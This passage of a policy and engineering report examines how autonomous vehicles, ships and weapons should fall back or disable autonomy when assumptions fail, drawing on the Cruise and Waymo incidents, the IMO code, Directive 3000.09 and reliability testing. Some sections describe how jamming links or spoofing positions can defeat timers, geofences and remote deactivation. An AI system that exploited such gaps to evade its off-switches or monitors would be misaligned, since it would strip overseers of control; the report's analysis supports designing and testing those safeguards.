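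On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran her over and stopped. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the taxi started moving again about 0.05 seconds later to pull out of the traffic lane. It reached 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h) and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). It stopped only because wheel slip triggered a separate failure response. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

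The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after one. One of the car's cameras showed part of the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software did not detect that a person was trapped. The car had also requested guidance from Cruise's remote staff, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that they connected when it was already partway through the manoeuvre. A person who joins at that point has a few seconds at most to understand what is happening.

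A simple inequality shows why the car should have stayed still. Let p be the probability that someone is trapped underneath, H the harm of moving in that case, and h the harm of remaining in the lane. Moving is the better choice only if

pH < h.

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car must be more than 99.99% certain that nobody is there before it pulls over. A car that has just hit something it cannot identify should not be that certain. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many faults, but after a collision the car must first check whether anyone is there, and the fallback logic did not do this adequately.

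### Road vehicles: the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm a decision, and these requests created a backlog. Cars stood still while they waited for a response. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

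At least three of the cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation agency. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline.

The number of stalled cars is less certain. SFCTA and KQED put it at more than 1,500, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo operated only about 1,000 cars in the city. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, quotes an official citing 1,593 "stoppages" in the company's data. The figure of more than 1,500 therefore probably counts stoppages, including repeat stops by the same car.

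Requesting help is a good fallback when one car has a problem, but it works poorly when a whole fleet has the same problem. Waymo told the city that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If each operator answers one request a minute, hardly anyone waits when 50 requests arrive per minute. At 100 requests per minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute, so a car that asks after ten minutes waits more than four minutes, and one that asks after an hour waits about 26. These request rates are hypothetical, but waits grow this way in any service once demand exceeds capacity, and planners who measure them on ordinary days will not see the problem.

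Waymo also explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but the company had to revise them to suit the size of its fleet. It gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also means that people check fewer crossings for safety.

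During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Parking at the kerb was a better fallback than waiting in an intersection, but Waymo ordered it only after congestion had formed. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, observed that some driverless taxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. A fallback chosen separately for each car does not account for this need for coordination.

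### Ships: the IMO code

IMO's code for autonomous cargo ships distinguishes several conditions that a designer might otherwise lump together as failure:

- In a degraded state, one function has left the conditions it was designed for, but the ship as a whole is still within its operating envelope.
- In a fallback state, the ship has left the envelope and is carrying out a response that its designers defined in advance.
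- In an unsafe state, it has left the envelope without reaching a fallback state, and an accident could follow.

Suppose a ship's cameras fail in clear weather. If its radar is enough for safe navigation, the ship is degraded but may carry on. If the radar then fails, the ship leaves its operating envelope and might slow down and anchor. If the anchor does not hold, the owner has to activate a contingency plan, such as sending a tug.

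Under the code, designers should define how a ship enters a fallback state, stays in it safely and recovers from it, and inspectors should be able to test the procedure. The ship should notify its crew and remote operators when it enters the state. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time. The ship's official record lists the conditions for each fallback, any differences between phases of the voyage and the order in which the ship tries them.

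Other provisions require the ship's machinery to support a fallback when the link is down, and its electrical system to supply enough power for it. Remote operators or the ship must be able to drop the anchor. If someone compromises the security of the remote control centre, the ship should enter a fallback state unless another location can take control. This covers intrusions that a rule triggered only by a lost link would miss.

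The code sets goals, such as avoiding harm to people and other ships, and leaves the choice of fallback to the designers and the national authority that approves the ship. This is reasonable for rules that cover many kinds of cargo ship, since a ship can anchor near a coast but not in water 4,000 metres deep. It also means that an approval is reliable only if the analysis behind it is sound.

There is little experience to judge that by, since the voluntary code took effect only in July 2026. IMO planned to develop the framework in December for collecting data on the code's use. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that IMO aims to adopt the mandatory version by 1 July 2030. The mandatory version is planned to enter into force in 2032, but IMO's road map includes a review that could change that plan.

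### Stopping or continuing in a degraded form

Engineers disagree about whether a system in trouble should stop or continue with reduced abilities. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe the classical approach, in which a system stops when it meets conditions for which engineers have not validated it. They accept this for many civilian machines but argue that continuing is often better in defence and crisis management, because "inaction can itself be a mission failure".

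Whether a failed mission endangers people depends on what the mission was for. If the patrol vessel stops looking for smugglers, the navy loses information but nobody is hurt. An air-defence system that shuts down during an attack leaves the people it protects exposed, and a vessel that halts while leading others through a minefield may strand them there. Sofia and colleagues also note that crewed aircraft may have to keep working after a failure because losing a function could be catastrophic. The white paper cites no military incident to support its argument, but the ambulance in San Francisco shows that a stationary machine can endanger people without touching them.

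The argument for stopping is that it is easier to verify than degraded operation. Engineers can test in an afternoon whether a vessel stops on command. In degraded operation, the vessel may behave differently depending on which parts still work, and ten components that can each work or fail allow 1,024 combinations. There is also the least evidence that a system's software can be trusted when the system is outside its operating envelope. The Cruise car would not have dragged anyone if it had remained stopped.

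Sofia and colleagues would let a system adjust its threshold for acceptable risk while it operates. This is the weakest part of their proposal if the system may choose the new threshold itself, because a high enough threshold makes almost any action acceptable. A commander could instead set the thresholds before departure, for example by accepting more risk to the vessel when it is helping people in the water. The vessel would then apply the threshold for its situation but could not set a new one.

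The Cruise and Waymo cases seem to support opposite sides, but moving the Cruise car injured someone within seconds, whereas the stationary Waymo cars did more harm the longer they stood. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes a public debate over whether safety or traffic flow should come first. That is a false choice because traffic flow also affects safety, as the delayed ambulance shows. Whether a car should stay stopped can therefore depend on how long it has been there, even at the same junction.

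### A graded series of fallbacks

A system can therefore begin with the response that is safest for the next few seconds and move to others as time passes. For the patrol vessel, a series for a lost link in open water might be:

1. After five minutes, stop selecting ships, break off any approach and slow to a speed at which the vessel can still steer.
2. After one hour, go to a waiting area that the planners chose in advance, away from shipping lanes and shallow water.
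3. After 24 hours, return to base, or go to a nearer port if fuel is short.
4. If the engine or steering fails at any point, anchor where possible, show the lights for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre and call for recovery on every channel.

The times are hypothetical and would be much shorter near a coast. At each step, the vessel gives up only as much of the mission as it has to. It loses a few minutes of ship selection after a ten-minute outage, instead of a week, and it still heads home if the outage is permanent.

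Grading does not remove the danger of choosing the wrong step. The Cruise car had more than one possible response, and it chose the harmful one because it misdiagnosed the situation. A design can reduce this danger by requiring positive evidence that a step is safe whenever that step could cause sudden, irreversible harm. If the vessel cannot tell whether there are people in the water near its propeller, it should assume there are and keep the propeller still. It should also ask for help at once, since the harm from waiting may grow.

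The fallbacks should also share as little equipment as possible. If three fallbacks each work 90% of the time and fail independently, all three fail once in 1,000 attempts. But if all three need the engine, and the engine has failed in 5% of emergencies, all three fail at least 50 times in 1,000. The last fallback should therefore work without the engine, satellite positioning or the main radio.

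Sofia and colleagues want a preset fallback to be cautious and to return control to the operator as soon as connectivity or confidence comes back. Returning control immediately is risky when the operator has been out of contact for hours, so the vessel should stay in its fallback state until the operator confirms the takeover, as in any other handover.

If a navy has 30 such vessels and a satellite fails, all 30 may enter the same step within minutes, head for the same waiting area and call the same two operators. The navy should therefore give each vessel its own waiting area and a different time to call. It should also rehearse with the whole fleet, because a test of one vessel would not show crowding in the waiting area or a queue of calls.

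## What policies require and how compliance can be tested

Policy determines whether a navy must fit its vessels with monitors, switches and fallbacks, though it may do so voluntarily as a precaution. The existing rule closest to CNA's proposal is a US directive on autonomous weapons.

### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

Directive 3000.09 governs how the US military develops, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. It classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The Department of Defense first issued the directive as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and replaced that version with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

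Both versions have a clause on what happens when a weapon cannot complete an engagement (roughly, an attack on a particular target) as its commander and operator intended. The wording changed in several places.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing, training and doctrine must do | "Ensure" that weapons follow the clause | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
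| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement, or "seek" an operator's input before continuing | End the engagement, or "obtain" an operator's input before continuing |
| Lost link on an uncrewed platform | A semi-autonomous weapon must not select and engage targets that no operator has selected | No separate rule |

The 2023 additions brought the clause closer to planning assumptions. If a commander intends an attack to take place only in clear weather, fog can now be a reason to break it off. However, the limits depend on what the commander and operator intend, and the directive sets no maximum, so a commander who intends an engagement to range over half an ocean can comply.

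The small change from "seek" to "obtain" is useful when an enemy jams the link. A weapon that only has to seek input could arguably continue after sending a request, but one that has to obtain input must wait for a reply or stop.

"Sufficient confidence" is a weaker standard than "ensure", but a more realistic one, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave. The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It contains no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but makes a senior official responsible for overseeing their establishment. The 2023 section on testing still begins with "to ensure", so the document uses both standards. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

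The 2012 lost-link rule banned any mode in which semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms chose their own targets after losing contact. The 2023 text drops that rule, but the effect is limited because such a mode is now subject to review. A semi-autonomous weapon by definition engages only targets an operator has selected, so a weapon with this mode would count as autonomous and would normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported that, according to advocates and experts, the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, although it grew from 15 pages to 24.

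### What the directive requires of a disablement switch

Neither version requires a switch that turns off autonomous functions when conditions change. The clause only covers ending one engagement, so the weapon can still begin another.

Suppose the navy arms the patrol vessel and lets it engage an attacking boat for up to ten minutes and within 5 kilometres. If the boat flees beyond 5 kilometres, the vessel must break off or consult its operator. When the fishing fleet arrives on day 9, the vessel could mistake one fishing boat after another for an attacker and finish each engagement within both limits. The clause would protect the fishing boats only if the commander had also set a constraint that none be present and the vessel could detect them.

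An example in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) shows another gap. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The drones may still be within their permitted time and area, but the formation the operator chose to target no longer exists.

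Other provisions of the directive come closer to requiring a way to disable autonomy. Weapons must have clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions, which would let an operator turn off target selection and leave navigation on. The operator must do this manually, so on a distant vessel it depends on the communications link. The directive does not require a timer, boundary or monitor that would turn functions off without an operator.

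The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for artificial intelligence in February 2020, and the 2023 directive incorporates them. The principle called "governable" requires the department to design its AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This is the closest of the department's own rules to CNA's proposal, but its trigger for deactivation is unintended behaviour. A vessel that approaches fishing boats exactly as its designers programmed it to may show none, even though the assumption that made the approach acceptable has failed. The requirement to detect unintended consequences would cover this case only if it includes consequences of a change in the surroundings.

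The directive addresses changing conditions at the level of the weapons programme. Before fielding, reviewers must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify and address changes in the operational environment, data and use that could contribute to failures. A modified weapon also needs a new review if its intended environment differs substantially from the approved one. Both provisions could catch a plan to move a weapon from the open ocean to a crowded strait. But a programme office that reviews its data every few months would not notice a fleet that arrives on day 9 of a mission.

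In urgent cases the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver covers the requirement for senior approval and the guidelines for the review. The clause on time and area also appears in a separate policy paragraph that the waiver does not cover, so it should still apply to a weapon that skips the review. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of such waivers. Outsiders have few other ways to check compliance. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

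None of this applies to the unarmed patrol vessel, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. The ethical principles cover the department's AI capabilities in general, so they would apply to the vessel's software if it counts as AI. A navy that wanted a timer on the vessel would still have to write it into the contract.

### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which is set out in full in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The first version of the directive stood for ten years, and an annual review is sensible for a policy on technology that changes this quickly.

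The memorandum does not mention the clause on time and area, but three of its provisions affect disablement. It requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Switching a system off is one form of corrective action, so a revised directive could comply while keeping the existing provisions.

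Its definition of robustness could work against disablement. A robust system maintains a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". CNA wants a system to be able to give up autonomy when conditions change, but a system that carries on fits this definition better. A vessel could meet both requirements if it kept navigating well in a storm and stopped selecting ships. Still, a contractor that must demonstrate robustness has a reason to set the limits for disablement as wide as possible.

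The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. A manufacturer therefore should not hold a key to the disablement switch. This removes one way for a thief or a company to stop a fleet. But a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault during a patrol then has to persuade the military to act, so the military needs someone who can receive the warning and use the switch at any hour.

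A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hasty update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians (Gallego, 2026). He added that allies might respond to an incident by withdrawing U.S. access to their bases or airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to manipulate badly tested weapons into causing one. He asked six questions, including how the department would prevent such manipulation and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

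The concern about manipulation is reasonable, since an adversary can send false positioning signals to a weapon as well as to a patrol vessel. But the letter contains no evidence that the department planned to remove any safeguard. Gallego describes weapons under the 2023 directive as geographically limited in use and open to termination. This somewhat overstates the clause, which limits engagements rather than missions. None of the six questions asks whether the clause will remain in force.

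Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* the following week. A defense official told the outlet that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition, which covers weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried about the update because the military has its own interest in reliable weapons. Horowitz thought Congress could make a difference by writing human judgement over the use of force into law.

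It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its September deadline, and therefore whether the clause still stands. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as pending. The department has meanwhile begun to build a command for uncrewed forces, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with dates for nominating a commander and reaching initial capability by October 2027. The article does not mention the directive.

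Congress could preserve some of the safeguards whatever the Pentagon decides. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require weapons to have methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Manual control is a poor fail-safe for a vessel 1,500 kilometres away, because the emergency may include losing the communications link. The draft would be stronger if it also required a safe state that the system can reach on its own, as the maritime code for cargo ships does.

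### International limits on duration, area and deactivation

Governments discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also covers scatterable mines. In 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. These limits apply to the whole operation, so they could restrict a 30-day patrol in a way that the US clause does not. But the agreement was not binding, and the phrase "when necessary" left each state to decide whether limits were needed. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 for binding limits of this kind, with human supervision and timely deactivation.

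The convention's review conference in November 2026 was a chance to turn such limits into law. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But decisions require consensus among the convention's 128 parties, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations.

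The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it is binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the text became weaker during the last night of the talks. At about 2 a.m. the draft still called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

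Løvold criticizes the outcome and concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to work elsewhere. The Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward, since the need for consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. Both descriptions fit the text. The group may still write limits on duration and area into a draft, but it doesn't have to, and any single state can block the result.

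Since 2023, the United States has promoted its own alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This closely follows the "governable" principle and has the same weakness, because it does not cover a system that behaves as intended in the wrong conditions. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no limits on the duration or area of operations.

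### Arguments over binding limits

Supporters of binding rules argue that existing law was not written for machines that decide on targets. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians regardless of how old a weapon's information is, but it sets no limit on that age. Limiting how long and over what area a weapon may operate would address this directly. It would also reduce the harm from assumptions that nobody thought to write down, since a weapon that stops after six hours cannot act on a false one for a week. Another argument for binding rules is that a treaty is harder to change than a national policy, which a president can order rewritten in three months, as NSPM-11 shows.

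JURIST reports that Russia says existing law already governs autonomous weapons, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. One advantage of voluntary norms is that governments can revise them as the technology changes, since the right time limit for a drone in 2026 may be wrong by 2030. A treaty could allow for this by requiring each state to set and record a time limit for every mission, without specifying the number of hours. This rule would be much weaker than a fixed limit, because a state could record a limit of ten years.

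The most common objection to binding limits is that they give a military advantage to an enemy who ignores them. NSPM-11 maintains that competitors already use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. How much a side would give up depends on the weapon. A 12-hour limit would not restrict a drone that can fly for only two hours, but it would remove most of the value of an armed vessel meant to stay at sea for a month. Gallego's letter partly answers the objection, since a military can lose its bases if one of its weapons kills an ally's citizens. That does not help a navy that needs month-long patrols and has no crews for them. The objection is therefore strongest for long missions, where planning assumptions are most likely to fail.

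Jamming is the more practical objection. If a weapon needs an operator's approval to attack, an enemy can disable it in combat by jamming the link. This is one reason militaries want more autonomy. Just Security describes a Russian munition, the V2U, which can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly select and attack targets by itself.

The objection applies to rules that demand constant supervision or remote deactivation, but it is much weaker against limits on duration and area, because a timer and a geofence work on board without a link. An enemy can still exploit these limits by jamming the link so that the timer expires before it can be renewed, or by sending false positions to the geofence. A planner can reduce the risk from jamming by matching the timer to the length of the task, so that a weapon on a four-hour attack does not need renewal halfway through. No timer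 setting solves the problem for a month-long patrol, so the navy has to either accept that jamming can disarm the weapon or use one that nobody can recall.

Checking that a state obeys such limits would also be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a time limit is a number in a program, which the state can change in seconds. Inspectors could learn afterwards from logs what limit applied, if the state kept the logs honestly and shared them. This weakens the case for a treaty more than the case for national rules, since a military can inspect its own software.

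### The reliability of the whole chain

Even a military with full access to its own systems has to show that disablement works. When an assumption fails, the system must detect the change, switch off the right functions and reach a safe fallback state. If detection works in 90% of cases, switching in 99% of the cases that the system detects, and the fallback in 95% of the cases in which the switch has worked, the chance that disablement succeeds is

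0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85.

Disablement would fail about three times in 20, although each part sounds reliable. A perfect switch would raise the overall success rate only from 84.6% to 85.5%, while improving detection to 95% would raise it to 89%. In the earlier example of a monitor with a very strict alarm threshold, detection worked in only 46% of cases, which would lower the success rate to 43%. A manufacturer that advertises a 99% reliable switch has therefore said little about whether the vessel will stop selecting ships when it should.

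Shared causes of failure affect a chain less than a set of backups. If detection, switching and fallback each have the overall reliability given above, the chance that all three work is between 84% and 90%, however their failures are related. The greater danger is that the three figures were measured in good conditions. A storm may lower all of them at once, and tests in harbour would not reveal this.

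Testers also have to define success before they begin. For example, the patrol vessel might have to stop selecting ships within 60 seconds, keep its other three functions working, and reach its waiting area and stay there for six hours. Without such a definition, a vessel that stopped selecting ships and then drifted towards a reef might pass.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

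(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that disablement fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. This number is 3 divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

The table gives the exact number of trials for different claims and the time one vessel would need if each trial took a full 30-day patrol.

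| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at sea for one vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 years |
| 1% | 299 | 25 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 246 years |

Nineteen trials without a failure are enough to support a claim of 85% reliability, but a system that is exactly 85% reliable would pass all 19 less than 5% of the time. A 95% reliable system would pass 38% of the time, and a 99% reliable system 83% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a supplier therefore needs a system much more reliable than the contract requires, or an agreement that allows a few failures in a longer series of trials.

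The Pentagon could use these numbers to define "sufficient confidence." For example, it could require 95% confidence that disablement fails in fewer than 1% of cases, which would take 299 successful trials. The right figure depends on how much harm a failure would do, so the requirement should be stricter for an armed vessel than for a survey vessel.

The false-alarm rate is easier to test, because every normal hour at sea is a trial. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% per hourly check takes 2,995 hours without an alarm, or about four patrols. Neighbouring hours resemble each other, so testers would need more hours in practice. They still need to test both the false-alarm rate and whether the vessel can stop, since a vessel that often disables itself without cause would pass any test of stopping alone.

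### Why long missions leave few trials

Trials on long missions are slow, and most of the time spent on them produces no evidence about disabling autonomy. If a fishing fleet enters the area on one patrol in ten, a navy would have to complete about 300 patrols to see 30 arrivals. The conditions of greatest interest, such as dirty cameras, a tired shore crew and low fuel, are rare at the start of a mission and typical of the fourth week, so a one-day trial is unlikely to include them.

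Software updates shorten the record further. The Department of Defense requires testing of any changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests, and the faults that followed Autosub's new recovery float show why. It also requires proof before fielding that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Both requirements are reasonable, but together they mean that evidence keeps going out of date. If a navy with ten vessels updates their software every month, each version completes ten patrols at most. Ten patrols without a failure rule out only a failure rate above 26%. Testers can carry over some evidence from earlier versions if the update did not change the disablement software, which is another reason to keep that software separate and simple.

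Funding also limits the number of trials. The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon's office of operational testing responsible for showing that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

Testers can save time by testing each step separately. Suppose they want to show, with 95% confidence in all three limits together, that detection fails in at most 10% of cases, switching in at most 0.1% and the fallback in at most 5%. They would need about 39 trials of detection, 4,100 of switching and 80 of the fallback, with no failures. A computer on a test bench could operate the switch once a minute and finish the switching trials in under three days, so only detection and the fallback would have to be tested at sea. If all three limits hold, the whole chain fails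 in at most about 15% of cases.

The trials must also vary in the conditions that affect the result. Eighty fallback trials on one calm day in the same harbour mostly repeat a single trial. If sea state affects the result, the testers should spread the trials over several sea states and report the results for each separately, which leaves fewer trials per sea state.

### What simulation can add

Simulation lets testers run far more trials than they would have time for at sea. A computer can send 10,000 fishing fleets towards a simulated vessel overnight, in every combination of waves, glare and radar faults that the testers can describe. This method is very good at finding failures, and each one is useful even if the simulation is imperfect, because engineers can check whether the real vessel has the same fault. The 2023 directive calls for testing updated software with automated tools, such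 as modelling and simulation, whenever feasible.

Simulation is much less useful for proving that failures are rare. The real failure rate cannot exceed the simulated rate plus the chance that the vessel fails at sea in a case that it passes in simulation. Testers can estimate that chance only by running the same cases in simulation and at sea. If 60 matched trials show no such disagreement, the chance is below about 5%, and 10,000 further simulations will not lower that bound. The proving-ground tests of self-destructing mines had a similar limitation.

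A simulation also contains only what its authors put into it. If nobody thought of floating pumice when writing the ten assumptions, it is probably missing from the simulator too. Independent testers help to find such gaps, especially if they have worked at sea and had no part in writing the assumptions.

Simulation is therefore best used to choose which trials to run at sea. If it shows that the vessel detects large fleets easily but misses three or four wooden boats in choppy water, the navy can hire a few wooden boats and wait for a windy day. Testers can recreate the fourth week by smearing the camera lenses, loading last month's charts and starting with little fuel. Staging 30 arrivals takes a few weeks, while meeting 30 by chance would take 300 patrols.

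### Endurance tests of uncrewed vessels

Uncrewed vessels have made voyages longer than the patrol vessel's journey to its station. In 2019 Leidos reported that its vessel Sea Hunter had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back without a crew, although people from an escort boat briefly boarded it to check its electrical and propulsion systems. In 2021 the Pentagon announced that a converted supply vessel, Nomad, had travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, 98% of the way in autonomous mode. A similar vessel, Ranger, had made much the same voyage the year before.

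These voyages show that autonomous navigation can work across an ocean for weeks. They are weak evidence about risk, because three voyages without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to 63% per voyage. The share of distance covered autonomously is also a poor measure of safety. The other 2% of Nomad's voyage was about 88 nautical miles and probably included the Panama Canal and harbours, where a mistake would have done the most harm. Sea Hunter had visitors on board during its voyage, but a patrol vessel 1,500 kilometres from shore has no escort boat to send a mechanic.

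Congress has also required the Navy to show that engines for larger uncrewed ships can run for 30 days without maintenance, the length of the hypothetical patrol. This is a hard test for a diesel engine, but it covers only one of the ten planning assumptions, the one about machinery.

The published results for these voyages do not report how often the vessels disabled their autonomy when they should have. A voyage can look like a complete success because nothing required the vessel to do so. A navy could measure this rate without longer or more distant voyages by staging failed assumptions, for instance by feeding the vessel a false wave reading or withholding a timer renewal. One staged failure every 12 hours on a 30-day voyage would provide 60 trials, the later ones on a vessel that had been at sea for weeks. If the vessel disabled its autonomy in all 60, that would put the rate at which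 it fails to do so below about 5% for the kinds of failed assumption tested.
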